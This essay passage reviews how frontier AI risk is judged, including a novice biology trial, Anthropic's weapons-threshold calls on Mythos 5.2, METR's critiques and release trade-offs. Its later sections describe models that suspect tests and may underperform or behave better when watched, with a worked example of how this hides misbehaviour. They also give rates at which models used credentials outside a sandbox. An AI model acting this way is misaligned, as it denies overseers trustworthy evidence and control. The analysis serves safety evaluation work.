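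After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of the time, but it does not rule out a doubling of their success rate.

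The trial also tested the participants' skill at using the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image for analysis, although a picture of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. If the concern is an untrained person with a chatbot, poor prompting is part of what the trial should measure. For a determined group that learns to use the models well, the results probably understate the benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

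These results are even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. In the DNA task, those models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, a weakness that newer models may not share. Some obstacles depend less on the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video teaches manual technique better. Another trial would be needed to find out how much these obstacles still limit novices.

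### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic has grown less certain that its models fall short of CB-2. In the system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's testing published in June 2026, it judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the two thresholds for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

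In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Its evidence included an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes these results from the system card:

- No report from any team so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
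- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis. But it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

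The argument that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous rests mainly on its low feasibility scores and poor scientific judgment. Some of these failures may have come from the test setup. The teams reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, and Anthropic said these problems were not necessarily due to the model's ability. A state weapons programme could fix such problems and would have far longer than 16 hours.

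The estimates of time saved suggest the opposite, but they are guesses about what would have happened without the model, and experts can get such guesses wrong. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably had not crossed CB-2, since it was only a modest improvement on earlier models. But he doubted that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability, for example if someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. He also wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. Leaving this out is a serious gap, because without a threshold the same judgment can be repeated through a long series of small improvements. Goemans and colleagues' template sets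 in advance a score that would defeat the argument.

### When limited ability is the main reason for low risk

Anthropic also has to judge the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

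METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

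That last doubt matters most for an inability argument. If risk is low because models are weak, the conclusion stops holding once they become strong enough to be dangerous, and the developer has to notice when that happens.

Earlier in the year, METR had raised a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

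It can be hard to tell when a model has become strong enough to meet a threshold such as doubling a company's rate of AI progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model was having this effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR had just estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). The estimate was for a somewhat stronger internal model, but he considered the two models close enough that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

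### Models that suspect a test

All of these judgments depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use, which is less certain if the model can recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

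A model that suspects it is being tested might deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous skill, or behave better than usual. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests for a harmful behaviour and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If it never misbehaves when suspicious and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the evaluators will see about two cases, a rate of 0.2%. Users who give the model no cause for suspicion will see a rate of 5%, 25 times as high.

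If the evaluators see no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule would normally put an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate. But if only the 40 runs without suspicion reflect real use, the limit rises to about 7%. Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, because 96% of the new runs would also be uninformative.

A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so a high rate of suspicion does not show that the results are wrong. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better recognition of tests might explain part of this drop, but it is probably not the main reason, because Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and its rate was almost as low,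 at 3.3%.

Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Transcripts of ordinary work are especially useful because the model is less likely to treat that work as a test. This makes METR's doubts about the company's monitoring more worrying.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill, or wrongly conclude that it has one. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the skill despite failing the tests, $L$ the expected loss from releasing such a model, and $C$ the cost of restricting a harmless one. Release has the lower expected cost if $pL<(1-p)C$, which means

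$$p<\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of restriction, the probability $p$ that the model is dangerous has to be below about 0.1%. The model's failure on tests can hardly justify that much confidence by itself. If safeguards would prevent 99% of the loss, the limit rises to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might accept a doubtful judgment about a model behind safeguards and reject the same judgment about a model that anyone can download.

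Anthropic's releases broadly follow this logic. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. It did not have to settle whether Opus 4 could give such help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards for biology, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. If the CB-2 judgment is wrong, these restrictions should reduce the harm, although they may not stop a skilled attacker.

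Too much caution also does harm, because medicine and legitimate research use the same knowledge. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. A developer can lift an excessive restriction within days but can't undo the release of a dangerous open model.

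Developers rely on inability arguments partly because the alternatives are less mature. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical now and as strong evidence when the margin of safety is large. Proving that a capable model will reliably behave well would probably take fundamental advances in research. Testing the harm directly, by having a model help build a weapon, would itself be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues say that developers already make inability arguments implicitly, and that writing them out lets others find their weak points.

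The gap between what models can do and what would be dangerous shrinks as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that models lack dangerous capabilities, but that developers would eventually have to argue that models with those capabilities would not cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to prevent this.
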